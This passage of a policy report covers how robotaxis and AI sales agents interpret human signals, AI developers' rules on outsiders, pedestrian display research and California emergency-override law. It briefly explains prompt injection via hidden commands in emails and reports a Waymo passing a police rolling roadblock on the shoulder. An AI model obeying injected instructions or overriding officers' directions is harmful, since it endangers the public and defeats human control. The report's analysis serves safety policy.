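When an officer in an intersection raises a palm towards an approaching robotaxi, the car's cameras have to pick out the person, arm and hand from far enough away to stop, perhaps at night or in rain. The car also has to keep track of the officer. In the collision behind Waymo's recall, the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests that the car moved off once the officer was out of view. A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when a passing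 bus hides the officer.

The meaning of a traffic officer's raised palm depends on more than the shape of the hand. It may be meant for this car or for the one in the next lane, and a similar gesture can be a greeting. If it means stop, it overrides a green light and applies until the officer waves the car on. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic recommends that countries treat an upright arm as an order for all road users to stop, except drivers who can no longer stop safely, so drivers have to judge whether the exception applies to them.

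Some signals are not in any handbook a newcomer is likely to have read. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, described the rolling roadblock, in which California highway patrol cars zigzag across the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan did not know the practice when he first met it, but he slowed down and stayed behind, since an officer swerving with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed. A Waymo caught behind one in 2026 tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. Hogan had worked out what the officers wanted from what they were doing, and a fixed list of gestures, however long, could not have given a car that ability.

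The car must then decide whether the person has the authority to direct it. A uniform is good evidence, but construction workers also direct traffic, and so may an ordinary driver after a crash. How much authority the car requires should depend on what the person is signaling it to do. It should normally slow or stop when a stranger raises a palm, even if the stranger has no official powers, because the gesture may warn of something the car cannot see. It needs a much better reason to obey a stranger who waves it through a red light. Impostors and pranksters complicate this, and the report covers the evidence on false authority later.

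Once the car has understood all this, it still has to respond correctly. It should stop short of the hose, leave room for the ambulance, and then stay there until the officer releases it. But stopping is not always the cautious choice. The cars that sat at dark intersections during the San Francisco power cut failed at this step, and better cameras alone would not have helped them.

### Reading "do not contact me again"

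Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sell accounting software by email, and the owner of a small bakery replies, "Do not contact me again." Any current language model can parse that sentence, but the agent may never receive it. The reply may go to an address that nobody monitors, or arrive after the agent has finished its task. A second agent, with no record of the exchange, may then email the bakery the following week.

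It is also unclear how much the baker's words rule out. Taken literally, they would let the agent phone instead, or contact the baker's business partner. A considerate salesperson would understand them as ruling out further sales approaches from the same company by any route, but would assume that the baker still wants to hear about a security breach involving their data. An agent told to get a meeting has a reason to choose the literal reading, so whoever deploys it should decide in advance how it will interpret such words.

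Unlike someone directing traffic on the road, the baker needs no official authority to tell the agent to stop, because people are entitled to decide who may pester them. But that entitlement is narrow. If the baker's reply had told the agent to delete the company's customer database, the agent should have ignored it. Developers have good reason to make agents wary of instructions in incoming messages, because attackers hijack agents by hiding commands in emails and web pages, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that ignores every instruction from outsiders is safer against such attacks, but it will also ignore the baker's request to be left alone.

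To act on the request, the agent has to end the conversation, enter the refusal in a record that the company's other agents and human staff check before they write to anyone, and tell its user why it stopped. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act already requires part of this by giving senders of commercial email ten business days to honour an opt-out request. A car finishes responding to a palm within a minute or so, but a company has to honour a refusal for years, which depends more on its record-keeping than on the model's intelligence.

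### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about outsiders

The developers of the language models behind many such agents publish documents on how the models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison here uses the constitution published in January 2026 and the Model Spec as it stood at the end of 2025.

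Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should act on, from everyone else it deals with, including the baker. The principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Anthropic wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of non-principals while it works for someone else. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. Claude also should not deceive or harm third parties on a principal's behalf, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That last rule matters a good deal to people who answer the phone, because a fluent voice may not reveal that the caller is an AI.

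OpenAI's chain of command puts its own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Outside text, such as a web page or tool output, has no authority by default. OpenAI's stated goals include preventing serious harm to people other than users, but its rule against misleading people focuses mainly on the user. It is less explicit than Anthropic about what a model owes a stranger it is talking to.

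The two companies take nearly the same position on requests from outsiders. The model should treat an instruction in an email as information to consider, not as an order. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, and a considerate agent would still give weight to the baker's wish to be left alone, because that wish is also information.

Neither company settled how much weight an agent should give a request to stop contact. If a user has told an agent to keep following up until a baker answers, and the baker tells it to go away, the documents offer general principles about care and harm but no rule that the baker's request overrides the user's instruction. They also leave open whether the next agent should honor a refusal given to an earlier one, which is largely up to the deployer.

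A narrow exception could fill the gap without weakening security much. Agents could honour any request from an outsider that only limits contact with that person, and treat all other outside instructions as information. An attacker who forged such a request might make the company lose a sale, but could not use it to steal data or redirect the agent. Some contact, such as legal notices and safety warnings, would have to continue regardless.

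### Whether anyone can test for it

The main objection to the norm is that it is too vague to enforce. An engineer can test whether a car stops within a certain distance, but there is no obvious pass mark for whether it "understands the signals people already use." Developers could not know when they had done enough, and careless ones could declare themselves compliant.

American law gives this objection some support. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for driverless systems, which it expects to turn into one or more federal safety standards. According to the agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), such standards must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. It would be hard for a rule that told cars to respond appropriately to firefighters to meet those requirements.

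Defenders of the norm can reply that human drivers have the same vague duty. No traffic code lists every gesture an officer might use, but drivers still have to obey the officer's lawful directions, and nobody proposes to excuse them until such a list exists. If a case goes to court, a judge or jury decides whether the driver should have understood the gesture.

The reply is right about fairness, but it doesn't solve the testing problem. A driving examiner can skip most of the social side of driving because the candidate has spent at least sixteen years among people and knows what a raised palm means. An examiner can't assume the same of software. And since the same software runs in every car, waiting for a court to find a mistake could expose a whole city to it. Regulators therefore need evidence before deployment that the software can handle the social side of driving, which they have never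 needed for human drivers.

Staged trials could test part of the duty. A tester could have an officer raise a palm at several distances, by day and by night, and then send a van between the officer and the car to see whether the car stays put. Human drivers could face the same scenes to set the pass mark. The tester could keep some scenes secret so that developers could not simply prepare for the test. The trials would not cover everything a competent driver understands, but they would catch the failure that led to Waymo's recall.

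For the remainder, regulators can require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. On 24 June 2026 the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe to adopt global United Nations rules for driverless vehicles. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and to monitor their vehicles after deployment. Regulators can also rely on recalls, because American recall law covers safety defects that break no specific standard. Waymo recalled its cars over hand signals although no federal standard covered how driverless cars respond to them.

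The baker's request would be far easier to test, because an auditor could send a company's sales agent the same five words from a few hundred addresses and count the messages that arrive afterwards.

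## Signals that driverless cars show to pedestrians

A driver who stops for someone at the kerb may look at them, nod or wave them across, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do this. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers and researchers have tried to replace these signals with devices on the outside of the car that use lights, words, pictures or sounds to tell people what the car is doing or about to do. Researchers call such a device an external human-machine interface (eHMI), or external interface for short.

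An external interface works only if the car shows the right signal and the pedestrian knows what it means. Pedestrians still have to adapt, but much less than Ng asked them to. Ideally, they would learn one signal that every driverless car uses. Human-driven cars offer a precedent. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) recounts that turn signals and brake lights began as optional additions to drivers' hand signals and only gradually took on standard colours and positions.

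### Lights, words, projections and lamps

*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) collected 70 designs that companies and researchers had proposed by mid-2019. The most common design is a light band, a strip of LEDs along the front of the car or all the way round it. The band pulses or sweeps from side to side when the car is giving way. Designers often make it cyan because red and green already have meanings in traffic, but *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) points out that some shades of cyan look green.

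Drive.ai, the start-up whose orange cars Ng had promoted in Texas, tried text and symbols on screens outside the car. Other designs project the message onto the road, and a Mercedes-Benz concept car could draw an illuminated crosswalk in front of a pedestrian. Some designers imitated the missing driver more directly. Jaguar Land Rover gave a test vehicle large eyes, and the engineering company Semcon designed a car that smiles.

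A marker lamp shows only that the car is driving itself, not whether it is about to stop. It is most useful when someone is sitting in the driver's seat without driving. De Winter and Dodou give the example of a police officer who sees the person in that seat making a phone call and could tell from the lamp that there is no reason for a fine.

None of these designs suits everyone. Most people who know the language understand a written word immediately, but they have to be close enough to read it. A light band does not depend on language, but people have to learn what it means. Bad weather and bright sunlight can make any visual signal hard to see. Sounds can reach people who are blind or looking the other way, but they are easy to miss on a noisy street and could become confusing if every car made them.

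Dey and colleagues also noticed that most designers had imagined one pedestrian crossing in front of one car. The choice of message matters much more when more people or cars are around.

### Why WALK can be dangerous

Suppose a robotaxi in the near lane stops for a woman who wants to cross, and a screen on its front shows the word WALK. The robotaxi partly blocks her view of the next lane, and she walks into the path of a car whose human driver has not seen her. The robotaxi was right to stop, but its message implied that the whole road was safe when it controlled only its own lane. If the screen had read STOPPING, she would have known what the robotaxi was doing and still had a reason to check the next lane.

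Someone the car has not taken into account may also act on its message, such as a man ten metres further along the kerb who reads the same WALK. For these reasons, the human-factors experts cited by de Winter and Dodou advise against telling pedestrians what to do, as does guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Tran and colleagues found that earlier reviews mostly agree that a car should give information about itself and leave the decision to the pedestrian.

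De Winter and Dodou suggest that a driverless car could safely tell pedestrians when to cross if it could establish that crossing was safe at that moment. Pedestrian traffic lights already give people instructions, and in experiments people understand WALK and DON'T WALK faster and more reliably than most alternatives. But a pedestrian light is normally part of a system that also shows red to drivers on the road being crossed. A robotaxi can't make other drivers stop, even if it detects their cars.

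Displays that describe the car's intention have problems too. In experiments, people who saw the word GO were unsure whether it meant that the car was about to go or that they should. Someone who reads STOPPING may still assume that the road is clear. A display could do more for safety by warning about a second car. De Winter and Dodou describe a design in which a parked car alerts pedestrians to an approaching vehicle they can't see. The ISO guidance suggests a similar display to tell drivers behind the car that people are crossing in front of it.

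### Whether pedestrians miss the driver

De Winter and Dodou give three arguments against external interfaces. Pedestrians mostly judge a car by how it moves, so they don't need a display to replace the driver. Designers can't agree on a standard. And displays can distract people, confuse them or lead them to rely too much on a signal.

The best-known evidence for the first argument is a street test by Moore, Currano and colleagues, reported in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They hid the driver of an ordinary car so that it appeared to be driving itself, and had it stop at a crosswalk in everyday traffic without any special signal. Every pedestrian crossed in front of it. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), which describes the same kind of test, adds that people crossed with little hesitation. A few were surprised,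 but most paid little attention to the apparently missing driver. Moore and colleagues concluded that the car's motion may be a sufficient signal in routine encounters. Limiting the conclusion to those encounters is sensible, because a car stopping at a marked crosswalk is one of the easiest traffic situations to understand.

In a study reported in 2019, Melissa Cefkin and colleagues tested a car in a busy city with a light strip that showed what the car was about to do. According to de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians often did not notice the strip, probably because they had so much else to watch. When the researchers explained it in interviews afterwards, most people liked the idea and said they would pay more attention once they were used to it. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the strip had helped them cross.

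In a trial of a driverless shuttle in mixed traffic, people also approved of a display that did not always help them. Of 30 people interviewed, 17 called the display necessary and another eight called it helpful, but 14 of the 30 said it had not made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

De Winter and Dodou, by contrast, argue that drivers' eyes do matter. In one study, 36 people walking around a parking garage wearing eye trackers often glanced at drivers. In a later online experiment, eye contact made no difference while the car was far away, and people could work out what to do without it. But when a car was slowing down or waiting, eye contact made them noticeably more willing to cross. Dey and colleagues had identified the same difficult moment, when a car is too slow to be an obvious threat but still fast enough that people doubt it will stop.

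De Winter and Dodou add that a vehicle's motion can mislead people too. In a European study of 56 crashes between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists at intersections, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle in 36 cases but misjudged the situation. Some thought the driver had seen them and would adjust. A display might correct such a mistake, but a car that reliably detects people and slows down would also work, even if nobody looked at the display.

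### A head start of about one second

De Winter and Dodou's strongest argument is that a display can give pedestrians earlier notice than a human driver can. A driverless car decides to stop before it begins to brake, and a display could announce that decision immediately, before the car's movement reveals it.

The main evidence is a 2019 virtual-reality experiment that de Winter co-authored. Twenty-eight people, averaging about 25 years old, wore headsets and stood beside a virtual street while about 340 cars passed. They held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 50 kilometres an hour, and those that gave way started braking 35 metres from the participant. The experiment compared cars without a display to cars with front brake lights, a moving light bar, a smiley or the word WALK. The display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away, which was before,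 at or after the point where cars giving way began to brake.

Participants felt safe for an average of about 65% of the approach and stop without a display and 75% with one. The difference was much larger when the car was 20 metres away. No more than five of the 28 participants felt safe then if the car had no display or one that changed late, compared with between 11 and 20 if the display had changed before the car braked or just as it started to.

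The earliest signal came 15 metres before braking began, a distance a car at that speed covers in about 1.1 seconds. Saving a second on each crossing is a small but real benefit on a busy road. For cars that did not stop, the displays made no statistically significant difference, although de Winter and Dodou later wrote that they made people more cautious there too. The experiment therefore shows that people were ready to cross sooner, but not that they were safer.

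The researchers also showed participants still pictures of each display and asked whether they would feel safe to cross.

| Display | "Yes" when it meant stopping | "Yes" when it meant not stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Word WALK | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Smiley | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Front brake lights | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Moving light bar | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 |

Seven people understandably misread the front brake lights, which were green while the car kept its speed and turned cyan when it gave way. Green made sense to the designers for a moving car, but a pedestrian could easily take it as permission to cross. After seeing these signals many times, some participants still misread them when they had no movement to go by.

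### When the light is wrong

A serious drawback of signaling before braking is that pedestrians have to trust the signal during the second when it is most useful, because they can't yet check it against the car's movement.

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a light that people have learned to trust is wrong. Sixty people each completed 50 trials in a University of Leeds simulator, which projected a virtual street around them and let them walk into the road. In each trial, a driverless car came round a corner at 30 miles an hour and either stopped for them or kept going. In three-quarters of the trials where it stopped, the car showed a pulsing band of bright white light. The band came on one second before the car began to slow for half the participants, and one second after for the others.

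In the first 36 trials, participants saw the band light up 18 times, always when the car was stopping. On the 37th, the band lit up but the car did not slow down. 35% of participants walked onto the road, and the virtual car hit some of them.

The light came on when the car was 38 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, away. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second needs three seconds to cross the lane, so anyone who set off at that pace when the light came on could not get across in time. Some people noticed their mistake and stepped back.

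Kaleefathullah and colleagues based their results on 53 people, after excluding seven who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping. The 53 almost never did this when the car kept going without a light, so it is reasonable to conclude that the light drew them into the road. The figure would probably be lower on real streets, because people take more care when a mistake could kill them. But real streets also have more distractions, and participants in the simulator only had to watch one car in one lane.

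This situation can arise even when the car is working correctly. Its light could accurately show that it is stopping for someone 30 metres further down the road, but a pedestrian closer to the car might assume that the light was meant for them.

The researchers expected fewer people to step out at the first failure if they were used to a light that came on only after the car had begun to brake, but this group did as badly as the group used to an earlier light. When the light failed again on the last trial, nobody in the early-light group stepped out, but some in the late-light group did. The researchers suspected that the early-light group had learned to wait and check, while the late-light group was used to a signal that left little time to do so. Trust in the car dropped sharply after the first failure and recovered almost immediately.

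Pedestrians in Cefkin's study missed a light strip in real traffic. Kaleefathullah's team brightened its light band after people in pilot tests overlooked an earlier version, and many participants then relied on it too much. Designers therefore have to make a signal noticeable enough to help, but not so convincing that people stop watching the car.

### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

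A convention would be easier to learn if the same signal worked for everyone. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one signal could do so in a virtual-reality experiment. Forty people each took part in traffic on foot, on a stationary bicycle and at the wheel of a simulated car. They went through 18 short scenes, some with bystanders or crossing traffic as distractions. In half the scenes, the driverless cars had a pulsing cyan band on all four sides.

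With the band, participants felt safer, trusted the cars more and found the scenes less mentally demanding. Their average rating of how safe they felt rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3. This held in all three roles, although cyclists felt less safe than the other two groups.

People's behavior changed much less. Pedestrians were no faster with the band. Cyclists took about 1.4 seconds longer to enter the intersection, perhaps because they spent more time looking at the cars. Drivers finished about 1.4 seconds sooner in a scene where three cars met at an intersection without signs and each had to wait for another. Slowing down can't settle who goes first when everyone is already waiting, so it makes sense that a signal saved time there.

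The experiment can't show that the light is safe to rely on, because the driverless car always gave way when it used the signal. It also doesn't show that people understand the light without being taught. In the introductory text, which is in their appendix, Colley and colleagues told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Yet they write that they did not explain the light's meaning because they wanted to test whether it was intuitive. All participants were between 21 and 30, and most were students, so the results may not apply to children or older people.

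### What reached the street and the law

In the most complete review of the field, Tran and colleagues analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, along with companies' designs, patents and official rules. They found broad agreement that pedestrians need some way to tell what a driverless car will do, and that any added signal should convey this simply. Researchers still disagree about whether pedestrians need an added signal when they can see the car move, and about what form it should take, such as light, text, sound or some combination.

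The dispute has lasted partly because the evidence is weak. Virtual-reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while tests with physical vehicles give more mixed ones. Only ten of the publications studied places where driverless cars were already operating or undergoing road tests. Tran and colleagues argue that researchers should compare designs over longer periods on real streets instead of testing more light bars in laboratories. They also propose asking when a signal helps, for whom and in what form, instead of whether all driverless cars need one.

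Companies have used far fewer signals than researchers have proposed. In 2020, Waymo introduced a small roof display that showed identifiers to help passengers find their car. By 2023, it could also show icons warning of people crossing or passengers getting in and out, and messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open. Mercedes-Benz received approval for turquoise marker lamps. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai relied mainly on their cars' movement to communicate. Tran and colleagues found no public record of special displays in wide use there, but they caution that Chinese companies' practices are poorly documented in English.

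Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can operate with few pedestrian injuries before any common signal for crossing exists. It does not settle the argument over signals, because the company's cars carried some external signals and nobody has separated the effect of those signals from that of the cars' driving.

When Tran and colleagues carried out their review, Singapore was the only country in it with an enacted law on external signals written specifically for driverless vehicles. Its rules for trials provide for distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is driving itself. China had drafted a national standard for marker lamps but had not adopted it. In the United States, the engineering association SAE International had published a recommended practice for such lamps, but this is not law.

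ISO has addressed more topics, but mainly with guidance. A 2018 report covers how driverless vehicles should communicate visually with people outside, and a 2025 document gives more detailed advice. ISO was also working on methods for testing such signals and on a series about delivery robots on pavements. De Winter and Dodou complained that the 2018 report gave almost no advice about what a signal should look like, beyond keeping it consistent with existing vehicle lights.

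Older lighting laws may prevent a company from using a good new signal. American and Canadian rules limit the colours, positions and flashing patterns of lamps on any vehicle, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols to be projected onto the road.

Tran and colleagues describe this as a funnel: many ideas enter research, fewer reach the street and the law permits only a handful. They see the narrowing as healthy because practical and safety requirements remove unsuitable designs. But researchers mostly agree on signals that show a car's intention, while the new rules and standards concentrate on lamps that show whether the car is driving itself. Someone waiting to cross needs to know whether the car will stop, which a marker lamp doesn't show. The lamp could even attract the people Templeton worries about, who step in front of cautious cars on purpose.

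### How much learning is reasonable

People appear to learn what a light means easily. The 28 participants in the 2019 experiment became significantly more willing to cross in response to the three wordless displays over nine encounters with each. The word WALK needed no significant learning. People who drive, walk and cycle would only have to learn a common signal once. If each company used its own design, pedestrians would have the same problem that firefighters have with company protocols.

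A signal's limits are harder to learn. Pedestrians would have to remember that a light may be meant for somebody else, that it does not control the car in the next lane, and that it can fail. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommended teaching people these limits, but a campaign would miss many visitors and young children. De Winter and Dodou also wonder whether people under stress would revert to what seems intuitive, despite having learned otherwise. If so, a green lamp that means "I am not stopping" would be especially dangerous.

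External signals are a reasonable addition for people who know them, but a car should not depend on them to keep anyone safe. It should slow early enough for people to notice, stop short of where they are crossing, and wait until they are out of its path. A light could then confirm what the car's movement already shows. Connecting the light to the brakes would prevent the failure in the Leeds simulator, where the car signalled a stop without slowing, but it would not help when a car brakes gently for someone else further down the road.

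For an ordinary crossing with one approaching car and a clear view, visible slowing and a complete stop will usually be enough. Pedestrians learn less from these movements when a robotaxi creeps forward, pulls over for a passenger or waits at an intersection where everyone else is also waiting. An extra signal can help most in those situations. Someone who can't see the car will miss both its slowing and any visual signal, and a sound would need testing with blind pedestrians before anyone relied on it.

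Emergency workers have received even less attention. Only three of the 620 publications in the review focused on groups such as construction workers and first responders. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, a signal that the car will stay where it is may be useful, but the firefighter still needs a way to make it move.

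## Emergency overrides for police and firefighters

Police officers and firefighters can direct a driverless car with signals only if its software recognizes the signals and responds correctly. Even very good software will sometimes fail to do this, and a crew at a fire can't wait for a software fix. Supporters of emergency overrides therefore want responders to have a control that works even when the car doesn't respond correctly to signals. For example, a firefighter could put a robotaxi in neutral and push it aside, or a dispatcher could order a whole fleet to stay out of a neighbourhood.

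An override helps most if it doesn't fail at the same time as the software it backs up. Suppose a car misreads one officer's signal in 100, and the override fails one time in 20. If the two failures are independent, the officer has no working control in one case in 2,000. But if the car doesn't respond to the officer because it has lost contact with the company, and the override also needs that contact, the override will usually fail too. San Francisco had a similar problem during the power cut of December 2025, when the cars got stuck and the company's hotline jammed on the same evening.

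### One fire under California's rules

In 2024, California passed AB 1777, a law that gives responders several ways to control driverless cars starting 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then wrote these into its permit conditions. The conditions for commercial service are in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Suppose an empty robotaxi has stopped in a narrow street and is blocking a fire engine from reaching a burning house. A dispatcher can call the company's emergency line, or a firefighter beside the car can speak through its two-way voice device. Either way, a person must answer within 30 seconds. The company's staff must be able to hold the car still, let the firefighter move it, or make it move as the firefighter directs.

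The 30-second limit covers only the time it takes to reach a person. No deadline applies to moving the car once someone answers, so a company could pick up in ten seconds and then spend 15 minutes working out how to get the car off a fire hose. The rule still addresses a real failure, since a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call to Waymo in December.

A dispatcher can send an emergency geofence, an order for driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The law lets the dispatcher describe the area by its address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and requires the dispatcher to say how long the order should last. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

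If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters can use it to immobilize or move the car, and the company must train them to do so. Ambulance crews can call the company and send geofences, but the override provisions don't mention these crews. That is an odd omission, since stalled Waymos have blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. The law also exempts goods trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice link and the override. The DMV opened California's roads to driverless trucks of that size in April 2026.

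A police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car endangered someone. Firefighters can't issue these notices, so a crew whose engine was blocked has to rely on a police officer who saw what happened.

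Under the rule, a notice carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record to act on. The DMV can demand sensor data and video. It can then reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, require a person in each car, or suspend the permit. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. Shutting down a whole service is a drastic response to one blocked fire engine, so the smaller penalties may be easier to use.

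### Two minutes to send an order

Under the geofence rule, a company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area within two minutes of receiving the message. It meets that deadline by sending the order, even if some of its cars stay where they are. A duty to clear the street would be stronger, because the company would remain in breach until its last car had left.

In a hypothetical case, a dispatcher sends a geofence at 9:00 for an area with 12 of a company's cars inside. By 9:02 the company has ordered all 12 to leave, and by 9:05 ten have driven out. One of the others is blocked by a parked fire engine, and the last has stalled because its software can't interpret the scene. The company has met its deadline for sending the order, but two cars are still in the crew's way. The geofence hasn't moved the stalled car, which is the kind most likely to cause trouble.

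During the power cut, a Waymo blocked an emergency unit on its way to the fire near Grant Avenue, even though the city had twice messaged companies to avoid the area. Companies had no legal duty to act on such messages then, and they may respond better now. But the incident shows that messaging companies doesn't guarantee a clear street.

The California DMV first proposed a rule closer to a duty to clear the street. Its April draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), defined an avoidance area as a place where driverless cars were "prohibited" until the agency that sent the geofence let them return. Commenters objected that this went further than AB 1777. The DMV agreed and adopted the law's narrower wording.

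The California DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), nevertheless described the stronger rule. It said that any car already inside a zone "must exit" and that companies could face permit restrictions or suspension if their cars violated this. A company that had sent its order on time could reply that it had done what the regulation required. The DMV could still restrict or suspend its permit if its cars posed an unreasonable risk, but a fire department can't know in advance whether the DMV will.

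A good reason not to make the duty absolute is that hoses and fire engines may block a car from leaving. It would be unfair to punish a company for failing to move a car when the fire department had closed the street. A fairer rule might require the company to tell the dispatcher, a few minutes after the geofence is set, which cars are still inside and who is coming to move them. The crew would then know whether to bring a second engine in by another street.

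The DMV also changed when a geofence ends. Under the draft, it would have lasted until the agency cleared it. It now expires after the period the official first specified, unless someone extends it. This prevents a forgotten order from closing a street to robotaxis for days. But if a fire lasts longer than expected, someone at the scene has to remember to extend the order, or the cars may return.

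### What the comments changed

The California DMV took public comments in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. The second round closed two days before the power cut, and the third opened a month after it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains the agency's changes, often attributing them to unnamed "stakeholders" and sometimes to the industry.

The biggest change for responders was to the manual override. The 2025 draft required one in every car, but the final rule applies only if a car has one. The DMV gave several reasons. AB 1777 did not require this, and commenters argued that vehicle equipment was a matter for the federal regulator, NHTSA. Companies worried that cars built without manual controls could not comply. Others feared that published instructions would help people misuse the system.

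Emergency responders have no guaranteed physical control over the cars that are hardest to move. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Waymo's cars already have an override, while Zoox makes cars without a steering wheel. A firefighter who needs to move a Zoox depends on the company's remote staff, which will usually be good enough, but not if the mobile network is down. A car without a steering wheel could still have a switch that releases its brakes, so that a crew could at least push it in a straight line.

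The DMV also dropped a requirement that companies state how many people they had to retrieve stopped cars, where those people were and how quickly they could respond. Commenters had objected, correctly, that these details change with operations. But a city needs roughly that information to know whether a company could retrieve 50 cars at once, and the DMV could have asked for a minimum or a range. The DMV can still request details about particular incidents, but by then the street may have been blocked.

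The final rule also weakened the requirement for an indicator inside the car, though this is a smaller loss. The draft required an indicator that responders could understand and that would show, among other things, when the car "will remain stopped", which a firefighter would want to know before walking in front of a stationary robotaxi. The final rule only requires an indicator that shows when the driving system is engaged.

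Other changes were sensible. The draft would have made companies update their instructions for responders every quarter, and the industry argued that frequent new versions could leave crews unsure which one applied. The DMV settled on an annual review. It also dropped the requirement that companies certify their software could identify every variety of emergency vehicle. Companies must now certify what matters to an ambulance driver, that their cars detect active emergency vehicles and respond as traffic law requires.

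The law firm Covington notes that the DMV kept its demand for a broad safety case despite industry objections. In several places, the agency was also bringing its draft back into line with AB 1777, the law it was implementing. The law required only an order to the fleet, and access to an override where a car had one.

### What SB 1246 adds

California's legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 1246, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 1246* (2026) by the legislative tracking site GovBuddy, differs greatly from the versions debated earlier that year.

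The main addition is a "local incident technician", whom the company must dispatch immediately when a driverless car gets stuck and blocks traffic, or when a responder or 911 dispatcher asks for help. The technician must have the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it. By July 2028, the DMV must adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, taking into account factors like distance, traffic and how many cars the company runs in the area.

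SB 1246 allows remote control instead of a physical override in commercial cars that have no manual controls. The company's remote staff must be able to move the car as responders direct, switch it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that responders can push it. If none of that gets the car out of the way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck.

Some provisions respond directly to the power cut. When a shared failure disables a substantial number of a company's cars in one area, the company must immediately tell local emergency dispatchers where the cars are and what state they are in. It must also acknowledge an emergency geofence within two minutes, although the acknowledgment only confirms that the message arrived. The company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it expects in its own planning.

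Remote staff must also be able to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider mobile network failure outside the company's control has cut off the car. It is fair not to blame the company for such a failure, but an earthquake could bring down the network just when crews most need to clear the streets. A switch on the car would still work, but without one, crews would have to wait for technicians to cross the damaged city.

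The state's police training commission must create a voluntary course on commercial driverless vehicles, including standard procedures for using overrides in an emergency. It must also create guidelines and a certification process for the override training that companies provide. Firefighters would benefit from better company training, but the new course is only for law enforcement.

Companies will also have to report technicians' response times to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. These would let cities compare companies, though averages won't show what happened in a single incident.

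### How much the penalties could cost

Under SB 1246, a city attorney or county counsel can sue a company for civil penalties, which go to the city or county. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each violation of the company's duties concerning technicians or fleet-wide failures, and up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs or interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes.

The 30 minutes start when a responder requests a technician, not when the car blocks the road, so any time a crew first spends on hand signals and the voice link doesn't count. If the firefighters give up and push the car aside themselves, the company may never exceed the limit, even though they did its work. Half an hour is also a long time to leave a car in front of a fire that, as Nicholson warned, can double in size in a minute.

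In the case of the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the power cut, staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. to ask when a field team would come. If a court treated that call as a request for a technician, the larger penalty could have applied after 5:58 p.m. if the car was still in the way. Penalties for all three blockages that the fire department recorded that day would have totaled at most $30,000, if each had lasted long enough. By comparison, Waymo's San Francisco parking tickets averaged about $52,000 a month between January 2025 and mid-July 2026.

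The smaller penalty could therefore matter more to a large company, since it applies to each failure to dispatch a technician immediately, with no 30-minute wait. On a night when hundreds of cars stall, a city might prove many such failures. The court may also consider causes outside the company's control, and Waymo would no doubt cite the power cut.

### The case for the bill and against it

Damon Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, argued for the bill in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026). AB 1777 had guaranteed that responders could reach a person by phone, but he wrote that existing law did not require companies to help at the scene when their cars crashed or blocked the road. Local crews could end up moving the cars, and he thought taxpayers should not have to pay for that.

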